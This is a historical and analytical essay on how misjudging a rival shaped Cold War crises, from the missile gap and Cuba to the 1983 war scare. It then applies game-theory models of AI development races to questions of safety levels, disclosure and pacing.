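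Eisenhower would not reveal the U-2 flights, so he could not explain why he was confident that there was no missile gap. Symington and other Democrats, who had heard the Air Force figures, thought he was foolish or had been deceived. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his successful 1960 presidential campaign.

The effort to find out whether there was a missile gap also did harm. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane sent to photograph suspected missile bases and captured its pilot. Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris two weeks later, and Eisenhower ended the flights over the Soviet Union.

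### Four missiles or twenty-five

The first satellite to return film, in August 1960, provided more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax but that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles.

In September 1961 the agencies issued a new estimate, which the State Department has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). In his memoir, quoted in the Bulletin article, Ellsberg recalled that the figure in it was "exactly four ICBMs", all at a base called Plesetsk, against about forty American ones. The declassified text gives 10 to 25 launchers. The analysts thought that Plesetsk might have as few as two of these, but that four or more were possible. Ellsberg's number matches what analysts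 worked out later. The United States was ahead under either figure, by ten to one using Ellsberg's and by between 1.6 and 4 to one using the estimate's.

The Air Force still dissented, putting the number at about 50. One of its intelligence chief's four main reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". He was inferring what the Soviets had from what he thought they wanted, the same reasoning that had produced the estimate of 500. But a government short of missiles also has good reason to bluster, as Khrushchev was doing.

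In the corrected estimate, the analysts explained their error. In about 1958, Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, because they were too cumbersome, and to wait for a smaller model. They kept testing the first type, which American analysts took as a sign that it would soon be deployed in large numbers. The Soviets did have 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. The analysts now expected them to have 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

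The United States went ahead with its build-up. Kennedy had sped up the Minuteman missile and Polaris missile submarine programmes soon after taking office, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Gresham, a military writer, says that the commander of Strategic Air Command had pressed for about 10,000. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. Poor information is only part of the explanation, since McNamara settled on the final number after seeing the corrected estimate. The Air Force, its supporters in Congress and uncertainty about what the Soviets would do next all kept the number high.

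### From the gap to Cuba

In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, said in a speech that the United States was well ahead in nuclear strength and that, even after a surprise attack, it could hit back with at least as much as the Soviets could deliver by striking first. The administration wanted to discourage Khrushchev from forcing a confrontation over Berlin, but the speech also publicly exposed his bluffing about Soviet missiles.

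Seven months later Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. He planned 40 launchers, 24 for medium-range missiles and 16 for longer-range ones. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962, so the Cuban bases would have roughly doubled the number that could reach the United States. Many historians therefore see the deployment as a cheap way to correct the imbalance that Gilpatric had exposed.

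Others emphasise the defence of Cuba. The United States had backed a failed invasion by Cuban exiles in April 1961 and was running a sabotage campaign against Fidel Castro's government. In his memoirs, Khrushchev gave defending Cuba as his main reason for sending the missiles, but added that they would also have evened up the balance of power. The contents of the shipments support both accounts. Missiles that could hit Washington were more than Cuba needed to defend itself. But the Soviets also sent tens of thousands of soldiers with short-range nuclear weapons, which were useful against an invasion and did not affect the intercontinental balance.

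If the strategic balance was an important motive for Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba, belief in the missile gap helped to create a danger even after it had been disproved. The case does not fit the spiral model neatly, because Khrushchev had himself encouraged the Americans to overestimate his missile force. The American build-up and the public correction of the estimate left him worse off than if he had kept quiet.

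### From air strike to blockade

On 14 October 1962 a U-2 photographed medium-range missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy saw the pictures on the morning of 16 October and called together about a dozen advisers, later known as the Executive Committee. He had publicly warned the Soviets the month before not to install such weapons, and they had assured him that they would not.

Most of the group at first favoured an air strike, and on the first day Kennedy said the United States would certainly take out the missiles. The advisers felt they had little time, and McNamara said any strike had to come before the missiles were ready, because nobody could promise to destroy them all before some were launched. He was arguing for preemption, but he feared the Soviets would launch in reply to the American attack. McNamara did not think the missiles changed the strategic balance, but the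 Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought they changed it substantially. Kennedy was more concerned about what would follow if he let Khrushchev defy a public warning. He suspected Khrushchev would move against Berlin next, and the group spent much less time on the possibility that Khrushchev wanted to protect Castro.

McNamara proposed a blockade that evening as a course between diplomacy and attack, and several arguments won people over to it in the following days. The planned strike kept growing because the Chiefs wanted to hit airfields and anti-aircraft sites as well, and an invasion seemed likely to follow. George Ball, the under secretary of state, compared a surprise attack on a small country to Pearl Harbor. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, took up the comparison, though on the first day he had wondered aloud about staging an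 incident as a pretext for war. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev, warned that killing Soviet soldiers could provoke Khrushchev into a rash response, and favoured a blockade, which would leave him time and a way to retreat.

Dean Acheson, whom Kennedy had called in from retirement, rejected the Pearl Harbor comparison because the United States had given ample warning. On 19 October the Joint Chiefs urged Kennedy to attack, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force told him that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich. The Munich comparison implied that Khrushchev would take restraint for weakness, while Thompson's argument implied that he would be more dangerous if cornered than if given a way out.

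Supporters of a strike had a strong argument against a blockade, which could keep new missiles out but could not remove those already in Cuba, and which gave the Soviets time to finish the launch sites. By 27 October the CIA believed that five of the six medium-range sites were ready to fire.

Kennedy chose the blockade on 20 October and kept the strike in reserve. The next day the general who would have commanded the attack told him that even a large strike was not certain to destroy every missile. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October, six days after he saw the photographs.

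### What the advisers did not know

The Americans thought about 10,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, but there were about 42,000. They had no proof that any nuclear warheads had arrived, but the warheads for the medium-range missiles were there, along with nearly 100 smaller ones for battlefield use. Soviet forces had aimed some nuclear cruise missiles at the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. McNamara and other veterans of the crisis first heard about the battlefield weapons from a Soviet general at a conference in Havana in 1992.

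An early strike would have killed many Soviet soldiers, and any surviving medium-range missile could have been armed and fired at an American city. An invasion would have sent more than 100,000 Americans against troops with nuclear weapons. On 22 October Moscow ordered its commander in Cuba not to use those weapons without permission. He might have obeyed under attack, but on 27 October Soviet officers there shot down a U-2, killing its pilot, without Moscow's approval. The danger was serious, although nobody can say how likely a nuclear exchange would have been.

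The blockade was also dangerous. Four Soviet submarines near Cuba each carried a nuclear torpedo. The American navy did not know this when it dropped small explosive charges to force one of them to surface. Accounts of how close the captain came to firing his torpedo differ and rest largely on later recollections. Acheson afterwards attributed Kennedy's success to plain luck.

On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy had publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, while visibly preparing to attack. Because he used threats and reassurance together, the outcome cannot show which mattered more.

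The blockade was safer than an invasion because it kept American soldiers away from Soviet battlefield nuclear warheads that nobody in Washington knew about. None of the most important facts came out during the crisis, so the blockade's advantage did not come from allowing time to learn more, which is the usual argument for delay. Kennedy's advisers could have debated for another month without discovering the warheads.

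### Were these cases picked because they turned out this way?

Kennedy's advisers were in this position partly because US intelligence had this time underestimated the Soviets. On 19 September 1962 the intelligence agencies judged it unlikely that the Soviets would put offensive missiles in Cuba, when the first ones were already on the island. John McCone, the CIA director, was nearly alone in suspecting them. He reasoned that the Soviets would not have installed new anti-aircraft missiles there without something important to protect.

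The best-known underestimate concerns the Soviet atomic bomb. In 1948 and 1949 the CIA put the earliest possible date for a Soviet test at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviets tested a bomb, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. President Truman announced the test three days later.

These errors belong beside the missile gap in any fair account of how Americans judged their rival.

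| Subject | American expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 |
| Soviet heavy bombers | About 500 by 1960 or 1961 | About 135 by mid-1960, on later American estimates |
| Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba | Unlikely | Already arriving |
| Soviet troops in Cuba | About 10,000 | About 42,000 |
| Soviet missile build-up in the 1960s | Slower growth | The Soviets sought to match or exceed the American force |

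The last row draws on the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, which blames the estimators for failing to see what sacrifices Soviet leaders would make to catch up. Four of the six errors understated the Soviet threat, so a writer could cite those to show American complacency, or cite the second and third rows to show that Americans exaggerate threats.

The reader who objected to Belfield's choice of cases therefore had a point. Two examples are enough to warn that capable people can race when no rival is racing them, but they can't show how often this happens or what a government should assume when it next sees a rival moving. Other races involved a real competitor. Soviet scientists, for example, were already working on a hydrogen bomb when Truman ordered an American programme in January 1950.

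Even a longer list of famous errors would not show how often alarm about a rival is justified, because correct forecasts rarely become famous. Few people remember that in 1961 US analysts correctly forecast the size of the 1963 Soviet ICBM force, or that their count of medium-range missiles was accurate. To estimate how often alarm is justified, a historian would have to collect and score every forecast of a rival's progress, including the dull ones.

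These cases help show how the errors arose. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but started from different assumptions, so they produced better forecasts of Soviet ICBMs but relatively poor ones of medium-range missiles. In 1949 the Americans assumed that Soviet industry was backward, and in 1957, after two surprises, they assumed the Soviets would build whatever they could as fast as they could.

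## The Soviet war scare of 1983

Twenty years after the Americans misjudged Soviet strength in the missile gap, the Soviet Union worried most about how the Americans intended to use their own strength. In the spring of 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, told his officers that Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. He made warning of such an attack the KGB's top priority. The Soviets called this effort RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack.

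Soviet commanders had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941, and they also had current reasons to fear another. Only 15 to 18% of Soviet missile submarines were normally at sea, and no long-range bombers stood ready for immediate take-off. The United States was also planning missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet ones in their silos.

### Blood drives and rare paintings

Much of what outsiders know about RYAN comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review for the White House declassified in 2015. Soviet officers abroad had orders to look for NATO war plans and mobilisation, but also for odder signs. In the United States they were to track movements of fine jewellery, rare paintings and gold on Wall Street. In Britain they were to watch banks, slaughterhouses and post offices, and to report blood drives. *The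 War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, describes an East German list from 1984 that adds museums closing to move their collections and unusually full car parks at government buildings.

In February 1983 Moscow told KGB stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. In principle, a long run of reports that nothing is happening is evidence of peace. But the London station sent alarming material because headquarters kept demanding and rewarding it, even though none of the station's political officers who worked on RYAN thought an attack was near. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong. In March 1984 Moscow praised a London report on a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting. That month the station also sent a top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise, using information from a British newspaper.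 KGB reports did not usually name their sources, so readers in Moscow could not tell where the information came from. The details from London come largely from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was spying for Britain and who defected in 1985.

A hypothetical example shows how such reports could mislead. Suppose headquarters starts with a 5% belief that NATO is preparing an attack, then receives ten independent signs, each with a 90% chance of appearing in peacetime and a 95% chance before a war. Its estimate should rise to about 8%. An official who thinks each sign is twice as likely before a war as in peacetime will reach about 98%.

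### The computer's score

The KGB had also developed a computer model in the 1970s, after warning the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer judge the balance of power without one. About 200 employees fed it military, economic and political data. The model scored Soviet power relative to American power, which it fixed at 100.

| Soviet score | What the KGB took it to mean |
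|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical level, below which the KGB and the military would tell the leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported a claim that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks if its score in the model fell below 40. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had based any military plan on the score, and could not say how much the model influenced policy. It suspected that the numbers appealed to Soviet leaders, nearly all of whom had trained as engineers.

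The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. The model measured only strength, so they inferred American intent from strength. A sluggish Soviet economy would therefore have lowered the score and increased the KGB's alarm even if nobody in Washington was thinking about war. In 1961 the American Air Force had made the reverse inference, inferring Soviet missile strength from Soviet intentions.

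### From the airliner to the false alarm

NATO planned to begin deploying American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe in late 1983, in response to Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at the same region. Soviet planners calculated that the Pershings would cut their warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The Pershing II's range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from its planned sites in West Germany, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500. This error worsened a security dilemma that already existed.

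Andropov became Soviet leader in November 1982. In June 1983 he met Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador. American notes of the meeting show that Andropov warned four times that miscalculation could lead to war. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains secret government records, has published the notes.

On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart that the Soviet authorities had been certain it was a spy plane. After the outraged American response, Soviet officials reportedly decided that the United States had engineered the incident to ensure that the missile deployments went ahead.

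On 26 September the early-warning system warned Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov that the United States had launched missiles. According to The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, he suspected an error and broke protocol by ignoring the warning. His doubt was reasonable because a surprise attack was unlikely and the satellites had reached full coverage of the American missile fields only that year. But RYAN rested on the belief that a surprise attack had become likely, and an officer who shared that belief might have trusted the warning.

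The article credits Petrov with averting a panicked retaliation, but no one can know whether he did. His superiors might also have spotted the fault, though they would have had perhaps ten minutes to do so, and Andropov's kidneys were failing that month.

### Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise that rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO responded with nuclear strikes on Eastern Europe.

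Earlier versions of the exercise had started with NATO forces already at general alert. This time the planners sent messages that moved them, on paper, from normal readiness through each stage of alert. They also tested new procedures for passing the order to use nuclear weapons from headquarters to lower units. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Soviet war plans had long assumed that a NATO attack would start under cover of an exercise. But Miles points out that Warsaw Pact intelligence had watched similar exercises every year and understood their purpose. He also notes that the White House kept several senior figures out of this exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal.

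Soviet forces reacted more strongly than in earlier years:

- From 4 to 10 November they suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.
- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would fire them.
- Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and some forces stood at ten minutes' readiness around the clock.
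- Moscow ordered its intelligence stations to report on the alert status of American bases and to look for signs of an attack.

The alert apparently ended by 11 November. The suspension of flights overlapped with a Soviet national holiday, which could explain it, and American intelligence detected no large-scale mobilisation. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought that limited, secret measures were consistent with preparations either for a surprise attack or for retaliating without first provoking the Americans.

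### Why Perroots did not respond

Leonard Perroots, later a lieutenant general, was then the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe. When he learned that Soviet air units had raised their alert level, he recommended that American forces keep theirs unchanged.

If the Soviets were frightened, an American alert would have given them the sign Moscow had told its officers to look for, and Soviet doctrine favoured striking first when a NATO nuclear attack seemed imminent. If they were putting on a show, an alert would have gained the Americans little. It would have helped only if the Soviets were about to attack, and most analysts expected to see a much bigger mobilisation before that, although the board doubted they would see one. Perroots could also raise readiness later if more signs appeared, but he could not have undone the impression an alert made in Moscow.

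Unlike Petrov, who thought his evidence was false, Perroots believed the evidence of a Soviet alert but thought it best not to respond. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told commanders in Europe that Soviet fears might have grown. He acted on instinct, and another officer's instinct might have been to match the alert.

### How the Americans read the scare

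British officials raised the alarm in Washington early in 1984, but some Americans suspected the Foreign Office of using the scare to make Reagan soften his language and delay the missiles. In May American analysts judged in a joint intelligence estimate that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation" with the United States. They cited the lack of general war preparations and noted that Moscow had good reason to feign fear, since it wanted to stir up the European peace movement and discredit Reagan before the November election. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the estimate, later described the Soviets as "just rattling their pots and pans".

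The analysts were more confident than their evidence justified. They admitted, deep in the text, that they knew little about how the Politburo made decisions and had not been able to study in detail how the Soviets saw recent NATO exercises.

A month later William Casey, the CIA director, sent Reagan a memorandum with a different view. His warning staff had listed Soviet measures such as longer military service, larger call-ups of reservists and the end of army help with the harvest. Casey argued that these cost too much to be mere bluster. As a costly signal, the measures were evidence against bluster, but they were not evidence of fear, because a government planning an attack would also have paid for readiness.

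Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviets could expect an American strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. Acheson had made the same mistake about NATO in 1949. McFarlane also wondered why the Soviets had not raised their fears through diplomatic channels. Andropov had come close to doing so with Harriman, although he warned of miscalculation and did not say that he expected an attack. In August a second estimate repeated the judgement of the first.

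Gordievsky's fuller testimony after his defection, and later reports about the computer model, changed some minds. In 1989 Perroots, who was about to retire, wrote a letter complaining that the intelligence agencies had never dealt properly with the episode. His letter prompted the board's review. The board concluded that some Soviet leaders had genuinely feared a first strike, and that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It acknowledged that part of its confidence came from information nobody had in 1984.

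The critics' objection to the analysts' methods does not depend on hindsight. They wanted analysts to give each explanation a rough probability and estimate the harm of wrongly rejecting it. If dismissing a real fear would have been twenty times as harmful as believing a false one, even an analyst who was 85% sure that Moscow was bluffing should have recommended quieter exercises.

A supporter of the deterrence model would reply that a successful bluff encourages more bluffing. That is a good argument against giving up the Pershing missiles, whose deployment a Soviet bluff would have aimed to stop, but a weak one against changing the script of an exercise.

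### The historians' dispute

Miles argues that Soviet leaders never thought Able Archer masked an attack and never considered striking first. He relies on the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies, where RYAN appears in 1983 as an unfinished research project. A month before the exercise, Kryuchkov told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions about it "have yet to be taken", and officials did not settle its final list of 292 indicators until 1986. In July 1981 Andropov had told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. Senior Soviet officials do not mention Able Archer in their memoirs, and Kryuchkov considered the shooting down of the airliner the most dangerous moment of the decade.

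Miles also objects that the link between RYAN and Able Archer depends on Gordievsky's recollections, since the documents he smuggled out show only that RYAN existed. In *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), published by the CIA, Benjamin Fischer noted similar gaps in the evidence, although he titled his conclusion "The War Scare Was for Real".

Other evidence also supports the case for a real scare. American intelligence directly observed at least some of the Soviet military measures. The National Security Archive has since published Soviet documents, including Politburo-level warnings from that autumn about the risk of war from NATO exercises. The Archive concludes that senior figures in the intelligence services, the armed forces and the Politburo feared a first strike "to varying degrees".

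Miles is persuasive about RYAN as a warning system, because nobody would have launched missiles on the basis of an unfinished computer programme. His account conflicts with the board's description of a model whose results already went to the Politburo every month, though the two may describe different parts of the same effort. But Soviet leaders could have been afraid without a finished RYAN, and many of their records remain closed. The RYAN files from the East German archives do not settle the matter either, because most of them do not deal with Able Archer, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

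The evidence seems to fit a position between the two. Soviet commanders thought an exercise could hide an attack and took precautions, but the political leaders probably did not expect an attack that week. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, later wrote that the Soviets might not have believed an attack was imminent, but they did seem to think the situation was very dangerous.

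If the sceptics are right, the 1984 analysts reached the correct conclusion with too much confidence, and the popular story that the world was on the brink of war in November 1983 is wrong. The case would show that an intelligence service can collect bad evidence for years without causing a war, partly because many of its own officers do not believe it. Perroots would still have chosen well, because he did not know what the Soviets thought and lost little by waiting. The shooting down of the airliner would also remain an undisputed case of misperception, because Soviet officers took an ambiguous act to be hostile and fired.

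## Models and experiments on racing with uncertain knowledge of a rival

Historical cases cannot show how much a wrong belief about a rival adds to the danger of a race, because each race happened only once. The missile gap, for example, cannot be rerun with better-informed officials. A formal model can isolate the effect of a single belief, though it leaves out most of what governments and companies deal with. The modeller writes down what each competitor wants and knows, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no competitor would change given the others' choices.

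### A race in which everyone knows who is ahead

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability *c*, which measures how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster, so if the winner chose 0.25, the risk of disaster is 75%, however careful the losers were.

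Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate the payoffs in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. A team that wins without a disaster gets 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If a rival wins without a disaster, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse a rival's win is for the team than its own. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

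Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest follower by *d*. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford, because it collects the prize only if there is no disaster. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than *d* below the leader's. If it stays behind it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, and if it overtakes it gets a little less than *s* − *d*. It therefore stays behind as long as

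(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, where *d* is its lead and *e* is the follower's enmity, or full safety if *d* is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.2, the follower's enmity makes a large difference to the leader's choice.

| | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Most safety the leader can afford | 0.25 | 0.5 |
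| Disaster risk | 75% | 50% |
| Follower's payoff if it stays behind | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Follower's payoff if it overtakes | Just under 0.05 | Just under 0.30 |

Armstrong and his co-authors gave all teams the same enmity, so nobody in their model can misjudge a rival's. But the effect of a misjudgement is easy to work out, because the *e* in the limit *d*/*e* is the follower's enmity. If *d* is 0.2, a leader who believes a rival's enmity is 0.8 when it is really 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The mistake adds 25 percentage points to the risk of disaster without any action by the rival.

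Underestimating one's own lead can be as dangerous as overestimating a rival's enmity. If the leader knows that its rival's enmity is 0.4 but thinks its own lead is 0.1 instead of 0.2, it again chooses a safety level of 0.25, as it would if it knew its lead but thought the rival was twice as hostile as it is. Americans made this kind of mistake in the late 1950s, when they believed they were behind but were ahead.

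A leader that makes the opposite mistake loses the race. Suppose the leader thinks the rival is mild and chooses a safety level of 0.5, but the rival's enmity is really 0.8. The rival sees this, cuts its own safety to just under 0.3 and wins. The risk of disaster is then about 70%, slightly less than the 75% that would have followed if the leader had judged the rival correctly, so in this example the mistake does not make everyone else worse off.

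Suppose a leader's enmity is 0.8, so it badly wants to avoid losing. If it cuts safety to guard against a hostile rival, it wins with a payoff of 0.25. If it trusts the rival, it gets 0.5 when the rival is mild and about 0.06 when the rival is hostile. Cutting safety is better only if the chance that the rival is hostile is above 57%. The threshold is that high because cutting safety raises the risk of a disaster, which the leader would suffer too.

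Bova and his co-authors look for a way to lower enmity without changing anyone's opinion of a rival. Under a windfall clause, companies promise to give away a share of any extremely large profits from AI, so each company loses less if a rival wins. If every company pledges half the prize to causes that each regards as only 20% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.8 falls to an effective 0.44. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can then choose a safety level of 0.45, and the risk of disaster falls from 75% to 55%. But the clause works only if the companies believe that the winner will pay, and Bova and his co-authors acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

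### When disclosure makes a race safer

Competitors in a real race do not know each other's capabilities exactly. *Racing to the precipice* concluded, surprisingly, that information can increase the danger. A numerical example shows why. Two teams have capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.6, so the stronger team leads by 0.2 on average. The model gives the following average risks of disaster under three assumptions about what the teams know.

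| What the teams know | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 62.5% | 25% |
| Only their own capability | 78% | 71% |
| Both capabilities | 75% | 52% |

In this model, teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team that does not know whether it is ahead has an even chance of winning, and cutting safety would improve its odds only slightly. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team cuts safety almost to nothing to keep some chance of winning. A strong team also cuts safety, because it cannot tell whether its rival is weak or close behind.

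Publishing both capabilities therefore lowers the average risk if the teams already know their own, and raises it if they know neither. The effect also varies widely between races. Compared with complete ignorance, publication makes a race safer when it reveals a lead of more than 0.3, because the leader can be more cautious, and more dangerous when it reveals a smaller lead. Only a quarter of the races in this example have a lead above 0.3.

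Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager also compared unknown, private and public capabilities in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), and concluded that disclosure can lower or raise risk. A government considering publishing an estimate of its rival's progress would need to know which effect to expect. Even an accurate report could do harm if the two are nearly level.

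More competitors also make the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 0.8 and public capabilities, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the average risk from 75% to 87.5%, because the leader is more likely to have a rival close behind.

These figures are for a single race in which each team chooses its safety level once. Teams can't observe a rival speeding up and react, and they can't slow down in the hope that the rival will too. One winner takes the prize, however small its lead. The ranking of the last two rows can reverse if capabilities vary much more widely.

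### Which game are the competitors playing?

People who argue against slowing down usually say that a country that stops while its rival continues will lose everything, so it has to race. This argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. Others think the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to slow down if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race.

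The same competitors can be in either game, depending on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose that leading alone is worth 100, sharing the lead is worth 60 and being left behind is worth 20. If both race, each has an even chance of leading or being left behind, which is also worth 60 on average. If either races, a disaster might leave both with nothing.

| | 10% risk: rival paces | 10% risk: rival races | 50% risk: rival paces | 50% risk: rival races |
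|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | 60 | 18 | 60 | 10 |
| Race | 90 | 54 | 50 | 30 |

With a 10% risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better by 30 against a rival that paces and by 36 against one that races, so neither misperceiving a rival's intentions nor knowing them perfectly would change a competitor's choice. Both sides will pace only if the payoffs change, for example through penalties for racing.

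With a 50% risk, the game is a trust dilemma, in which a competitor does better by pacing only if it thinks the chance that its rival will pace is above two-thirds. A competitor that is 70% confident of this paces. If an ambiguous act by the rival reduces its confidence to 60%, it races, and the rival, which may have meant no harm, then has good reason to race as well, as in the spiral model. Inspection and costly signals are far more useful here than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a competitor that becomes convinced its rival will pace will want to pace too.

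The more dangerous the technology, the less a competitor needs to trust its rival in order to pace itself rather than race. If racing carried a 70% risk of disaster, a competitor should pace itself as long as it thought there was more than a 29% chance that its rival would too.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, derive the same division from a model of two companies whose research may cause a disaster that ends both companies' profits. When the risk is low relative to the profits from further development, each keeps going whatever the other does. When it is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. The dispute over which game the competitors are playing is therefore partly about how dangerous advanced AI is.

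Two blog posts favor the view that the race is a trust dilemma or something close to it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, on the forum LessWrong, disputes the claim that if one country does not build the technology, another will. *The Selfish Moratorium* presents work by Roussel and colleagues (2026), who argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all strategically important fields. The post disputes the common view that the United States and China are in a competition that neither can leave on its own.

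A competitor deciding whether to race has to consider its rival's estimate of the danger as well as its own. Suppose one side thinks the risk is 50% and the other thinks it is 10%. The first would like to hold back if it could trust the second to do the same, but the second will race whatever it expects the first to do. The second need not be hostile, so the first could be right about its good intentions and still be wrong to expect restraint. In that case, sharing evidence about the danger might do more good than declaring peaceful aims.

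The two games differ in what a competitor would do if it were certain that the others would stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These are the answers people in a trust dilemma would give, but they are not costly signals, because nobody was offering a guarantee that the others would pause.

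Companies can also race into disaster without misjudging their rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the market is large enough, companies race to build artificial general intelligence even though building it has a negative expected value for them. If that describes the industry, better information about rivals' intentions would not stop the race.

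### Slowing down when the newest models are hidden

In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking companies would do this without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster until the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. After that, the risk rises as the gap between the company and safety research widens.

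A company's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own capability grows and shrink at a lower rate *β* as its rival's grows. To summarise the danger, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, rising risk. Its size determines what the companies can sustain:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies cannot keep pacing, because each gains by racing whatever the other does.
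- If it is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, mutual racing and mutual pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety research moves at half the maximum speed, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so both outcomes are possible. Both companies would do better if both paced. But a leader that slows down against a rival that never does gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep it racing if it expects the rival to race.

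Better safety research reduces the danger and also makes racing less attractive. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.75 in this example, the boundaries would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. Under a constant hazard of 0.9, mutual racing would then no longer be an equilibrium, even if neither company changed its beliefs about the other.

The model so far assumes that each company can see how advanced the other is. In practice, companies train models and use them internally before anyone outside knows what the models can do. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it. A company can then break an agreement to pace and race in secret until its rival sees the first release. By then its lead equals the delay multiplied by 1 − *g*, so a longer delay makes cheating more profitable.

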